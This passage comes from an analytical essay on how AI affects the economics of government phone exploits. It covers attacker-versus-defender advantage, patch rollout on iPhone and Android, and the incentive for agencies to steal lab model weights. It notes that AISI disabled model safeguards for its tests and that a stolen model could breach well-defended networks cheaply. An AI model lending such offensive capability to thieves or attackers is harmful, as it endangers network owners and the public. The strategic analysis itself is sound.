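| $20 million, two years | $100 million | $2 million | $20 million |

In the second row, AI finds new flaws quickly, so the agency can easily replace an exposed exploit. Even if discovery were certain, it would cost the agency only about $2 million. In the third row, Apple and Google have used AI to fix most of the flaws that attackers could find, so working exploits are scarce and the agency has a much stronger reason to save the one it has.

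Officials and researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, believes attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. RUSI expects the danger to be greatest during a transition period, before defenders have adopted the same tools. Phones may get through that period sooner than company networks because Apple can write one fix and send it to every supported iPhone, though many Android owners have to wait for their phone's manufacturer to release fixes.

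There is little sign so far that AI has led to a wave of new phone exploits. *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the CoreGraphics flaw was only the second zero-day of its kind that Apple had fixed in 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks on organisations had increased since September, but that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. We can infer little from either finding about top-tier agencies, whose attacks may take years to come to light.

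AI probably weakens the deterrent effect of exposure for the next year or two. An agency that can use the best models should find it easier to replace exploits, and the exploits it already has are more likely to stop working if it saves them. Later, phones could become hard enough to attack that agencies start to ration their exploits again.

AI is also making the labs' secrets more valuable. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, and a thief who stole the weights could do much the same. An agency that stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights would have a model that can break into a well-defended network for about $168, which could justify losing several phone exploits to get it.
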